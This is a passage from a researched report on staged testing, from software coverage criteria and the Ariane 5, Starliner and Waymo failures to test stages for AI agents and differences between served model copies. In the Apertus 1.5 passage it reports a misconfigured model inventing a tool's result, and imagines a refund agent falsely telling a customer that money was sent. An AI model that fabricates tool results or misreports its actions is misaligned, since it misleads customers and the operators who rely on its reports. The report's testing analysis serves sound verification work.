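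Statement coverage, the weakest measure in DO-178C, means that every statement has run at least once. It can miss an "and" that a programmer mistyped as "or". Decision coverage also requires each yes-or-no decision to have come out both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires evidence that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose the cruise controller should engage when A is true and either B or C is true, where

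- A means that the driver has switched the system on,
- B means that the driver is pressing "set", and
- C means that the driver is pressing "resume".

Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: system on | B: "set" | C: "resume" | Does it engage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

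TTF and FTF differ only in A, so they show that the main switch affects the decision. TTF and TFF differ only in B and show that the "set" button does too. TFT and TFF do the same for "resume". A decision with $n$ conditions generally needs at least $n + 1$ tests, whereas trying every combination takes $2^n$.

With three conditions, MC/DC saves only four tests out of eight. But Hayhurst and colleagues report two decisions with 36 or more conditions in software from five aircraft computers. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many aviation developers surveyed considered the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

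The four tests can still miss a mistake in the logic. If a programmer wrote "B or C, but not both" instead of "B or C", all four would give the same results, because none of them has both buttons pressed. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that only a test with both inputs true can distinguish these two versions of "or".

How a programmer divides the code also affects the result. Suppose one line checks whether the driver has pressed either button, and a second line combines that answer with the main switch. The tests TTF, TFF and FFT then give full MC/DC for each line separately. However, the only test that uses "resume" has the system switched off, so the tests never check whether that button engages the cruise control.

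Full coverage also cannot reveal a missing requirement. If the specification omits the brake pedal, the code may engage the cruise control while the driver is braking, and every test will pass. Coverage reveals little about errors that depend on particular values or on timing. The instruction that failed on Ariane 5 had run without trouble on Ariane 4, where the number it converted was small enough to fit.

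### When a simulator's results count as evidence

Most early test results come from a simulated car, so engineers also need grounds for trusting the simulation. They judge it for a particular use. Suppose the model of the car assumes 200 newtons of air drag and 157 newtons of rolling resistance at 20 m/s. If the driver lets the 1,600 kg car roll out of gear on a level road, the model predicts that it will slow by

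$$\frac{200 + 157}{1{,}600} \approx 0.22 \text{ m/s}^2$$

If the real car decelerates at 0.25 m/s², the true resistance is 400 newtons, 43 more than the model predicts. That error is about 4 per cent of the 1,100 newtons that a 4-degree hill adds, and the controller's integral term will correct for it, so the model is probably good enough for testing hill climbs. It is much less suitable for predicting fuel consumption on a level road, where the error is 11 per cent of the total resistance.

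NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, makes this kind of judgement more systematic. Assessors score a simulation from 0 to 4 on several factors, including how well its results match measurements, where its input data came from, and how much its results change when the inputs change slightly. United Nations guidelines for automated driving cover five properties of a simulation: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the intended assessment.

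In both schemes, a good score for one use does not automatically count for another. The FAA takes a similar approach when a company wants to simulate a design model in place of some reviews. The company has to list each objective it intends to meet through simulation and justify in detail how the simulation meets it.

Good evidence about one part of a test cannot make up for missing evidence about another. Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about deployment is only as strong as the weakest evidence it depends on. For example, a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) rig can provide strong evidence about the control unit's timing, but if its simulated roads are always dry, it cannot support a claim about braking in the rain.

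### What a run without failures can prove

A team might hope to skip these arguments by testing a system for so long that its reliability becomes obvious. Statistics shows how long that would take. Suppose a system fails in a fraction $p$ of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5 per cent and take logarithms:

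$$n \ln(1 - p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1 - p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes $n$ trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true failure rate is below $3/n$, because a higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 correct refunds in a row, for example, a shop could conclude only that its support agent gets fewer than about 1 in 100 wrong.

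The same rule works for hours or miles. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate by testing, a company would need three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. With 1,000 computers running in parallel, the test would still take 342 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that testing cannot establish reliability at this level. It also rejects the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. That calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, and proving independence would take just as much testing.

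The numbers for cars are smaller but still large. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need

$$\frac{3}{1.09 / 100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. One fatal crash, which could be bad luck, would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. A company with thousands of cars can cover the distance much sooner, but by then the public is already exposed to the risk.

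These calculations assume that the system stays the same and that test conditions match those in service. If the company updates the software halfway through, it needs a separate argument for counting the miles from the earlier version. Repeating one simulated hill a million times adds almost nothing after the first run, because the same program with the same inputs gives the same result. The inertial units' good record on Ariane 4 did not carry over to Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory.

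For these reasons, the standards also rely on evidence about the design and how engineers produced it: reviews, traced requirements, test coverage, code analysis, and independent checks. Hayhurst and colleagues write that the statistical methods used for physical devices do not work for software. Physical parts may wear out at random, so a spare is likely to keep working when one fails, but a software fault appears in every copy at once whenever its trigger occurs.

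Design evidence doesn't produce a failure rate either. DO-178C has no formula for converting 71 completed objectives into a probability, and the figure of one failure in a billion hours that Rapita Systems lists beside level A is a target for the aircraft function as a whole. Engineers have to judge whether the completed objectives are enough, and they rely largely on the safety record of earlier aircraft.

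### How Ariane 5 passed its gates

Ariane 5's engineers planned their tests in levels, each meant to check what the previous one could not. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought it reasonable to replace a real unit with a simulator in the system tests, but only after a careful check that earlier tests had covered everything the simulator would leave out. The inertial units did not meet this condition. Their supplier had tested them in harsher environmental conditions than Ariane 5 was likely to produce, but had never run them through the rocket's countdown and flight path.

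The supplier could have run this test on the ground by putting a unit on a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and feeding it simulated acceleration signals. The Board concluded that the test would have exposed the fault.

One objection to including real units in the later simulations of the whole flight was that the results would be less precise, because the units worked in 1-millisecond steps and the simulator in 6-millisecond steps. The Board answered that engineers could have demonstrated the precision separately, by analysis, and used the less precise simulation to check that the units worked with the rest of the rocket.

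Engineers had also come close to finding the fault in a review. They identified seven variables that could cause an error of this kind and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent and believed that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had compared those three with flight-path data, and one of them caused the failure.

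Several of the companies and agencies involved had agreed to this decision, but the code contained no explanation of it, so outside reviewers were unlikely to notice the assumption. The Board recommended bringing in external reviewers to examine the substance of such arguments "rather than check that verifications have been made".

### How Starliner passed its gates

In December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule without a crew on a test flight to the International Space Station. The capsule was supposed to set its clock from the Atlas V rocket during the final countdown. According to The Space Review's *Starliner software setback*, the software included the instruction to read the rocket's clock but not the requirement to wait until then. Starliner read the time too early, so its clock was 11 hours off. After separating from the rocket, it skipped the engine firing that should have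 put it into a stable orbit. Controllers commanded the firing from the ground, but by then the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station.

Boeing had tested the Starliner mission in pieces because a continuous run from launch to docking took more than 25 hours. Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* reports that the joint simulation with the rocket's maker ended when the capsule separated. The missed engine firing was due about half an hour after lift-off. Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, acknowledged that running the test for a few more minutes would have exposed the clock fault.

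While Starliner was still in orbit, engineers searched its software for other mistakes and found one that could have destroyed the spacecraft. Before re-entry, the capsule separates from its service module, which then has to steer itself away. Commands must be assigned to thrusters differently after separation, but the software kept the same assignment. The service module could have struck the capsule and damaged its heat shield.

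Boeing had tested this part of the software with an emulator in place of the real thruster controller, which was in New Mexico for engine tests. The emulator also had the wrong thruster assignment, so the software passed. During the flight, with the real controller back in the laboratory, engineers repeated the sequence, found the fault and sent the capsule a correction. A test with either the real controller or an accurate emulator would have revealed the fault before launch.

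A joint NASA and Boeing review eventually made 80 recommendations. A NASA news release reprinted as *CST-100 Update* (2020) lists 21 of them about testing and simulation, including a full test run of the mission before every flight with as much real flight hardware as possible. Another recommendation was to check that tests covered every software requirement that had several logical conditions. The clock requirement was one of these, since the capsule had to read the rocket's time, but only during the final countdown.

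Boeing required important hardware to be in the laboratory before a qualification test could begin. NASA and Boeing later ran end-to-end rehearsals of the mission with the crew in a simulator connected to the control rooms.

The review also raised questions about NASA's oversight of Boeing's gates. NASA's Steve Stich told SpaceNews that the agency had perhaps assigned too few people to Boeing's software. It had paid more attention to SpaceX, whose development methods were less traditional, and may have trusted Boeing because the two had worked together for so long.

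Engineers also had to decide what to do about a known defect in Starliner, a problem that more testing would not have solved. The Space Review reported in 2026 that tests before the 2019 flight had indicated that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits allowed. NASA accepted the spacecraft and launched two astronauts in it in 2024. It temporarily lost control on its way to the station, and in 2026 NASA gave the flight its most serious mishap classification, although nobody was hurt. The programme's managers were among the people deciding whether Starliner was ready, and witnesses told investigators of a belief that those managers could succeed only if it launched.

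## How did self-driving cars change the stages?

Engineers can read the formula in a cruise controller and simulate the physics of the car it controls. Self-driving cars are harder to test because much of their software is trained on examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and because the people around a car react to what it does. These two features make self-driving cars the nearest precedent for AI agents.

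The older gates work poorly for such software. Engineers cannot trace a requirement such as "slow down for roadworks" to a line of code, because no single line implements it. Code coverage also becomes much less informative. A neural network puts every image through nearly the same sequence of multiplications and additions, so a single photograph of an empty road can exercise almost all of its code.

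Developers still put the brakes, steering and computers through the older stages. For the driving software they added new ones:

| Stage | Surroundings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | A recorded drive | Nobody in the recording reacts to the car |
| Reactive simulation | Simulated road users who respond | They may not respond as people would |
| Closed track | A real road with staged encounters | It offers few situations |
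| Public road with a safety driver | Real traffic | The driver's interventions hide what the car would have done |
| Driverless service in a limited area | Real traffic and passengers | Any remaining fault can harm the public |
| Driverless service in a wider area | New roads, speeds and weather | Evidence from the first area may not apply |

### Why a recorded drive misleads

A developer can test each new version of the software on thousands of recorded drives. This is a sound test for some parts of the system, such as pedestrian detection. The car's next move doesn't change whether a camera image contains a pedestrian, so engineers can score the software's answer against the recording.

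Replay becomes misleading when the software controls how the car moves. Suppose the recorded car drove at 20 m/s with another car 30 metres behind it at the same speed. A new version of the software detects a plastic bag and brakes gently, at 1 m/s². After $t$ seconds, the test car is $t^2/2$ metres behind its recorded position. The car behind keeps to its recorded path, so after just under 8 seconds it drives through the test car. The replay registers a crash that almost any real driver would have avoided.

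Replay can also hide a fault. Suppose the recorded car edged into a junction and an oncoming driver waited. If a new version of the software hesitates there, the oncoming driver in the replay still waits, so the hesitation looks harmless. On the street, that driver might take the hesitation as a signal to go and start moving just as the car does.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) compared how well driving programs predicted recorded human driving with how well they drove in simulation. A simple program that ignored all other traffic was among the best at predicting what the human driver did, but it drove poorly when it controlled the simulated car.

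### Road users who react

Reactive simulation closes the loop by letting the other road users respond. A common formula for a following driver, the intelligent driver model, sets the acceleration to

$$a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the follower's speed, $v_0$ the driver's preferred speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead, and $\Delta v$ the rate at which that gap is closing. The desired gap, $s^*$, is larger at higher speeds and when the gap is closing. The other values describe the driver: a maximum acceleration $a$, a comfortable braking rate $b$, a minimum gap $s_0$ and a time gap $T$.

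Take a driver who would like to travel at 25 m/s, with $a = 1.5$ m/s², $b = 2$ m/s², $s_0 = 2$ metres and $T = 1$ second. At 20 m/s and 30 metres behind the test car, this driver holds an almost steady speed. If the test car then brakes for the plastic bag and the follower holds its speed for two seconds, the gap is 28 metres and closing at 2 m/s. The desired gap has risen to about 33.5 metres, and the formula gives

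$$1.5\left[1 - 0.41 - \left(\frac{33.5}{28}\right)^2\right] \approx -1.3 \text{ m/s}^2$$

The follower brakes, and the false crash disappears.

However, a simulated driver that follows this formula is never distracted. If the simulated cars behind always brake in time, software that brakes sharply for plastic bags will seem safe. Some developers therefore train simulated road users on recorded traffic, which makes their behavior more varied. But the recorded traffic includes few crashes, and most recordings show how people behave around human drivers. People may behave differently around a driverless car.

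Simulation also lets engineers vary a situation systematically. They collect situations from crash records, recorded drives and their own lists into a scenario library, where each situation has adjustable values. In a scenario where another car cuts in, for example, they can change its speed, the gap it leaves and how sharply it turns. Trying every combination of ten values for each of six quantities turns one scenario into a million runs, but those runs test only cut-ins.

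### Testing among real drivers

After simulation and track tests, a company sends the car into traffic with a trained safety driver ready to take over. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) records more than 9 million miles driven under the state's testing permits in the year to November 2025. It also describes the annual reports on when safety drivers took control.

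When a safety driver intervenes, they may prevent a crash, but engineers can't see whether the car would have coped on its own. To find out, engineers have to simulate the next few seconds, which again requires predicting how other people would have reacted. The safety driver can also fail. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

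In shadow mode, a human drives while new software runs without controlling the car. Tesla has used this on its customers' cars. In 2019 its head of AI, Andrej Karpathy, described how the company developed software to predict when a car in the next lane would cut in. Tesla ran the predictor in shadow mode, collected the cases it got wrong, retrained it on them, and repeated the process before letting its predictions affect the driving.

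Running the software without letting it control the car works well for testing predictions of cut-ins, because the other car soon either cuts in or doesn't. It works less well for testing decisions. If the software would have braked and the human did not, the disagreement doesn't show who was right, and nobody sees what braking would have caused. A shop that runs a support agent on live messages without carrying out its actions has the same problem.

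### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A cruise controller that holds exactly 72 km/h into a sharp, wet bend has no malfunction but could still kill the driver. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a function that works as designed but is inadequate, either because the specification leaves something out or because the system performs too poorly in some conditions, as when low sun dazzles a camera. It also covers misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee.

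A fault in the robotaxis of Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, fits this pattern. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it could not cross, but slow down instead of stopping.

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 classify situations by whether they are known and whether they could lead to harm. They can deal with a known danger by improving the design or restricting where the car drives. To find unknown dangers, which are harder to deal with, they run varied simulations and long drives in real traffic until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The rule of three limits how much they can conclude from the driving alone.

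### Rules for cars and aircraft that learn

The first binding UN rule on automated driving, Regulation 157, took effect in 2021. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at first only up to 60 km/h. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. The regulation includes a model of a careful human driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a dangerous cut-in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, so a car moving at 20 m/s travels 23 metres before it begins to brake. Regulators can use the model to distinguish crashes that a careful driver would avoid from unavoidable ones.

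For systems that drive in more varied conditions, UN experts combine simulation, track tests and drives in real traffic with an audit of the company and monitoring of its cars in service. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a draft regulation that follows this approach, with a final vote planned for June. The draft requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

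Aviation regulators have started with more modest uses of machine learning. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them, and left more autonomous systems for later. A developer has to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent them, and test the trained model on separate data. The developer then checks, much as in a back-to-back test, that the model behaves the same way after it is converted to run on the aircraft's computer. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI for comment.

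The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use. It proposes starting with low-risk applications and building on experience. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods of approval, so manufacturers cannot certify a system against it as they can with DO-178C.

### Waymo's evidence

Waymo describes a safety framework with guidelines for deciding, before each release, whether the candidate software is safe enough, and a safety case that subjects this process to independent analysis. The company judges how well the car avoids collisions by comparing it with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger. This is stricter than comparing it with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or distracted.

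Crash statistics come afterwards, as a check on those decisions. Through June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. By the company's own analysis, human drivers in the same areas have 3.77:

$$1 - \frac{0.67}{3.77} \approx 82 \text{ per cent fewer}$$

Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95 per cent less common. The human rate for injury crashes includes an upward adjustment for crashes not reported to the police.

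An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin and on a broader measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), that rate was 68 per cent lower than human drivers', although in Austin Waymo's rate was higher. Waymo's more recent figures for Austin show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes.

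These results are strong for city streets but do not extend to freeways, which Waymo's human benchmark excludes. A good record also does not rule out a new fault in the next release. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces a fault in how the cars respond to school buses to software released on or after 20 August 2025. In September a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the incident by monitoring its cars in service.

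### The freeway suspension

Waymo expanded its service in steps. It began public freeway rides in late 2025, and that November California enlarged the area where its cars could operate, as CBS News reports in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The freeway step went badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the spring events, and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) quotes the filing that followed in the autumn.

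| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software across the fleet and starts returning to freeways on 25 June |
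| 1 October – 6 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes eight more times. Waymo updates the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways, and Waymo stops freeway rides nationwide |

In one of the autumn incidents, on 5 November, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101. The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (Inquisitr, 2026) quotes California's Department of Motor Vehicles as saying the incursions occurred "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions". On 19 November, Waymo filed one recall over closed lanes and another over manual traffic control. The closed-lane recall covered 4,488 vehicles and still had no final fix at the end of the month,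 according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

The earlier stages had not shown that the cars could handle closed lanes reliably, but it is less clear which stage should have revealed the problem. The July recall report gives two causes, which call for different tests. Some cars failed to recognise a construction zone, which engineers can test for by replaying camera images. The software also gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Testing how the software sets priorities requires a closed loop, because the car's choice changes where it is and what it meets next.

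The June software addressed both causes, but the report does not describe the tests it passed before the cars returned. A team can rerun the May closure until its cars avoid it every time, but the cars could still encounter a different arrangement of cones in October. That would be the kind of unknown danger engineers are meant to look for under ISO 21448.

The update may still have helped. Cars entered closed lanes 13 times in the April and May incidents and 11 times between 1 October and 9 November. The rate per mile could have fallen if the fleet drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, but these counts alone are not enough to tell.

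Nobody could have spotted the problem from Waymo's crash record, because none of the 24 entries caused a reported collision or injury. The lack of injuries is weak evidence that such entries are harmless. Even if all 24 were independent, the true injury rate could be as high as one in eight by the rule of three. They were not independent, since seven cars made the mistake on the same day.

Waymo's monitoring found the failures, and the company could withdraw its cars from freeways while continuing to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. It also went back a stage on freeways, where testing continues with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Before driverless cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo has to give the state evidence that they can detect and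 respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

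## Which test stages have counterparts for AI agents?

Every stage that car and aircraft makers use has at least a rough counterpart for AI agents. The match is closer for stages that test software than for stages that depend on a physical machine.

| Engineering stage | Agent counterpart | What becomes real | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop (MIL) | The model responds to an invented scenario in text | The model's choice of action | Loose: an agent has no separate design model |
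| Software-in-the-loop (SIL) | The production harness runs with mocked tools | Prompts, permissions, memory and handling of tool calls | Close |
| Processor-in-the-loop (PIL) | The same tests run on the exact model service the shop will use | The served model | Close, but outputs vary between runs |
| Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) | The agent works in a sandbox with real software | The way the tools behave | Partial: the sandbox makes the surroundings more real, not the controller |
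| Track test | The agent works in a staging copy of the business | Connections between the shop's systems | Partial: a track has real physics, but a staging copy has no real customers |
| Shadow mode | Shadow deployment | Customers' messages | Close, with the same weakness |
| First flights | Canary release | Payments, emails and customers' reactions | Partial: customers are not test pilots |

### The refund agent at each stage

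In the text scenario for the customer whose £40 kettle arrived broken, a tester puts the complaint and the shop's rules in a prompt and asks the model what it would do. If the model refuses a refund that the rules allow, the tester has found a problem without building any tools. But unlike MIL, this test gives the shop no reference for a later back-to-back test, because the model being tested may be the same one that will serve customers.

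At the next stage, the production harness runs the model with mocked tools. These return invented or recorded replies in the real tools' format and have no effect outside the test. The tester can make the refund tool time out to see whether the agent checks the payment or requests another £40, and can check that the harness blocks a £150 refund until a manager approves it. Recorded replies, like a recorded drive, do not change in response to what the agent does.

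A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent runs real software without reaching outside systems. The shop could install its order database there with a test version of its payment software. If the agent requests the refund twice, the tester can see whether the software rejects the duplicate or pays again. A staging copy connects all of the shop's systems and uses test orders. It might reveal that each refund also triggers an automatic email, so the customer gets two contradictory messages.

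In a shadow deployment, the agent reads live messages, and the shop records its proposed actions without carrying them out. The shop sees how real customers write, but if the agent asks for a photograph, the customer never receives the request. In a canary release, the agent acts for real on a small share of the work, perhaps 1 per cent of complaints, and the shop can withdraw it. Like the orbiter's glide tests, a canary release limits the conditions but has real consequences, although the orbiter's pilots knew they were testing a new aircraft.

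### Published sequences

Singh and colleagues propose a sequence close to engineering practice: an offline benchmark, simulation, SIL, HIL, a supervised field trial and continuous monitoring. Each stage drops an assumption of the previous one. For example, the offline benchmark uses fixed inputs, whereas in simulation the system's actions affect what comes next.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists six stages for testing agents. Testers replay known failures, run simulations, and then try the agent in a sandbox while people and programs attack it. They then move to shadow deployment, a canary release and monitoring. The paper's detailed description treats the attacks as a separate stage, which makes seven. The sandbox imitates outside services instead of running them, so it is closer to SIL than to HIL.

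*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) offers a checklist for the periods before, just after and long after launch. It recommends that, before launch, an organisation test complete tasks in a staging environment that mirrors production, and judge the agent by its results over many runs or by the steps it takes, rather than by the output of one run. The checklist relies on human review, monitoring and a way to roll back, and includes neither shadow deployment nor a canary release.

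All three sequences are proposals, and none of the papers tests whether its order catches more faults than another. None of the sequences has a separate stage for the served model, although Qi and colleagues ask testers to log the model's version.

Some evidence supports two other sequences, but neither covers a business agent from start to finish. *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) describes five stages that engineers used to prepare four large models for service: small-scale tests, recording typical agent sessions, sizing the system, pre-production and production. When the engineers replayed recorded sessions, the system sent most requests to a few servers and left the others almost idle. This had not shown up with public test data, because the sessions in that data did not all begin with the same long prompt.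 The sequence covers speed, capacity and task success, but not safety.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a seven-stage procedure for upgrading the skills of a simulated robot arm. They planted faults in some of the upgrades. When the arm adopted every upgrade immediately, 60 per cent of activations in the final round were unsafe, compared with none under the staged procedure. Task success was 73 per cent without the stages and 67 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The sandbox accounted for 60 per cent of the detections and shadow deployment for the other 40 per cent, including every case of excessive retrying. This is evidence that the two stages find different faults. The proportions may not carry over to a shop, because the researchers chose the faults and simulated the "live" inputs.

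### Why there is no single ladder

A car's controller has a natural order of development, since engineers need code before they can run it on a processor, and a processor before they can build a control unit. An agent has no such order. The shop can make its tools, data, users and consequences real separately:

| Test | Tools | Data | Users | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocked tools | Imitated | Invented | Simulated | None |
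| Sandbox | Real software | Invented | Simulated | Only inside the sandbox |
| Shadow deployment | Real for reading, blocked for acting | Real | Real, but they never see the agent's replies | None from its actions |
| Trial with staff | Real | Real orders placed by staff | Employees acting as customers | Real but small |
| Canary release | Real | Real | Real | Real |

One test is clearly more realistic than another only if it is at least as real in every column. By that standard, a canary release is the most realistic test and a test with mocked tools is the least. Neither a sandbox nor a shadow deployment is clearly more realistic than the other, because the sandbox runs real refund software on invented complaints, while the shadow deployment receives real complaints but issues no refunds. Since no refunds are issued, an agent could pass a month of shadow deployment and still refund a customer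 twice the first time a request times out.

The shop could therefore start with a shadow deployment if its main worry is whether the agent understands complaints, or with a sandbox if its main worry is duplicate payments. It needs both before the canary release. If it starts with the shadow deployment, however, an agent that nobody has tested for leaks would be reading live messages with customers' names and addresses.

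Car makers also mix real and simulated surroundings, for example by driving a real car among virtual ones. But their target processor may not exist until late in development. The shop can use the served model from the first day, so it has little reason to leave that check until the third stage, and Gretz and colleagues put it first.

### Is the served model the one that passed the tests?

The shop may choose a model for its published test results and then buy access from a hosting company that offers a model of the same name. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats the thing under test as a "served model instance", which includes the version, the numerical precision, the text-generation settings and the way the service handles tool calls.

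| What can differ | Possible effect on the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Number precision | Rounding shifts the probability of each next word, which can change a borderline decision |
| Prompt template, which arranges messages in the format the model was trained on | The model continues the customer's complaint instead of answering it |
| Tool-call parser, which turns the model's text into a request the harness can run | The harness never receives a valid refund request |
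| Context limit | The shop's refund rules drop out of a long conversation |
| Sampling and stopping settings | The model chooses unlikely words more often, or keeps writing after a tool call |

According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a provider can also reduce the model's reasoning budget or switch to a smaller model when demand is high. If it does this rarely, customers can't detect the change from the text alone.

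Such differences can have a very large effect. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. In a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 successful tool calls, while the vLLM copy made 218.

The investigation found three faults in how the model and the serving software fitted together:

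- vLLM left out a setting, so the prompt ended without the marker that opens the model's turn. The model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.
- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a different data format, and the template copied the raw computer notation into the prompt.
- The parser accepted tool-call labels in only one format and threw away calls with a slightly different label. Moonshot's service avoided the problem by correcting the labels in earlier messages before the model read them.

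After repairs to the template, the vLLM copy succeeded on 1,007 of 1,325 attempted calls. In some of the failures, the model tried to use tools that were not in the request. Moonshot's service has a component that prevents this, so the model's good record there was partly due to the software around it.

The total number of attempted tool calls was now close to Moonshot's, but some came at the wrong time. About 18 per cent were made on requests that needed no tool call under the benchmark, and the copy missed about 15 per cent of the calls the benchmark required. A shop that compared only the totals would not have seen these errors.

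A wrong setting can also produce a more dangerous fault than a missing tool call. Before the release of the language model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), outside testers found that a faulty configuration let it write past the end of a tool call and invent the tool's result. A refund agent with this fault could request £40, write its own confirmation and tell the customer the money was on its way, although the payment system never received the request. The testers confirmed that correcting the configuration fixed the problem. They also found that 8-bit numbers caused almost no loss of quality, while using 4-bit numbers in one part of a smaller version produced invalid values. Lower precision is not always harmful, but the shop has to test the version it will use.

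The same model's replies often differ between hosting companies. Wu and colleagues sent the same 12 short prompts many times to six outside services that hosted a DeepSeek model, and the spread of replies from each differed from the official service's. *DiFR* (2025) gave 2,000 identical prompts to five hosted copies of a Llama model and found that some diverged from its reference much more than others. Neither result shows that a service is worse, since a harmless change of template can also alter the wording of replies.

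Wu and colleagues found little connection between these differences and accuracy on a set of hard science questions. Long agent tasks may be more sensitive. In a test of command-line tasks on the service with the most extreme deviations, the pass rate was 83 per cent for the quarter of tasks with the least exposure to the model's output and 14 per cent for the quarter with the most. The link is only a possibility, because longer tasks are often harder anyway and the gap between this service and the comparison did not widen steadily.

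The software developer Simon Willison argues that tool calling is especially vulnerable to differences between providers, and that a shared conformance suite would help. Moonshot publishes checks of this kind for its own models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists one test of when the model calls tools and whether the calls have the right format, and another with long outputs, which can reveal precision problems that don't show up in short ones.

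For the refund agent, a reasonable check would begin with a few scripted requests through every connection the shop uses, because Gretz and colleagues report that a mismatched parser can harm one connection without affecting the others. The shop should then run complete refund cases, including long conversations. It also needs to record what it tested. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model family's name is not enough, because results can depend on the exact revision, template, number format, serving software version and default settings. Since a provider can move requests between differently configured servers, the shop should repeat the check at different times and after any announced change.

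### Back-to-back tests when outputs vary

EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* works much like a back-to-back test. It sends Moonshot's official prompts to another provider and compares the tool calls with a recorded baseline. This is practical for single replies but less practical for a complete agent task, which has many steps, because two good runs can take different steps.

Gretz and colleagues measured how different the routes can be by recording an agent on 40 hardware-repair tasks and 40 security tasks, then running the same tasks again with the same models. The overlap between the tools called at each turn was 0.20 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cruise controller's test, with a tolerance at every time step, would therefore give a false alarm on almost every run.

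The shop can compare success rates instead. Suppose the evaluated model handles 92 of 100 refund cases correctly and the served model handles 88. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{100} + \frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{100}} \approx 0.042$$

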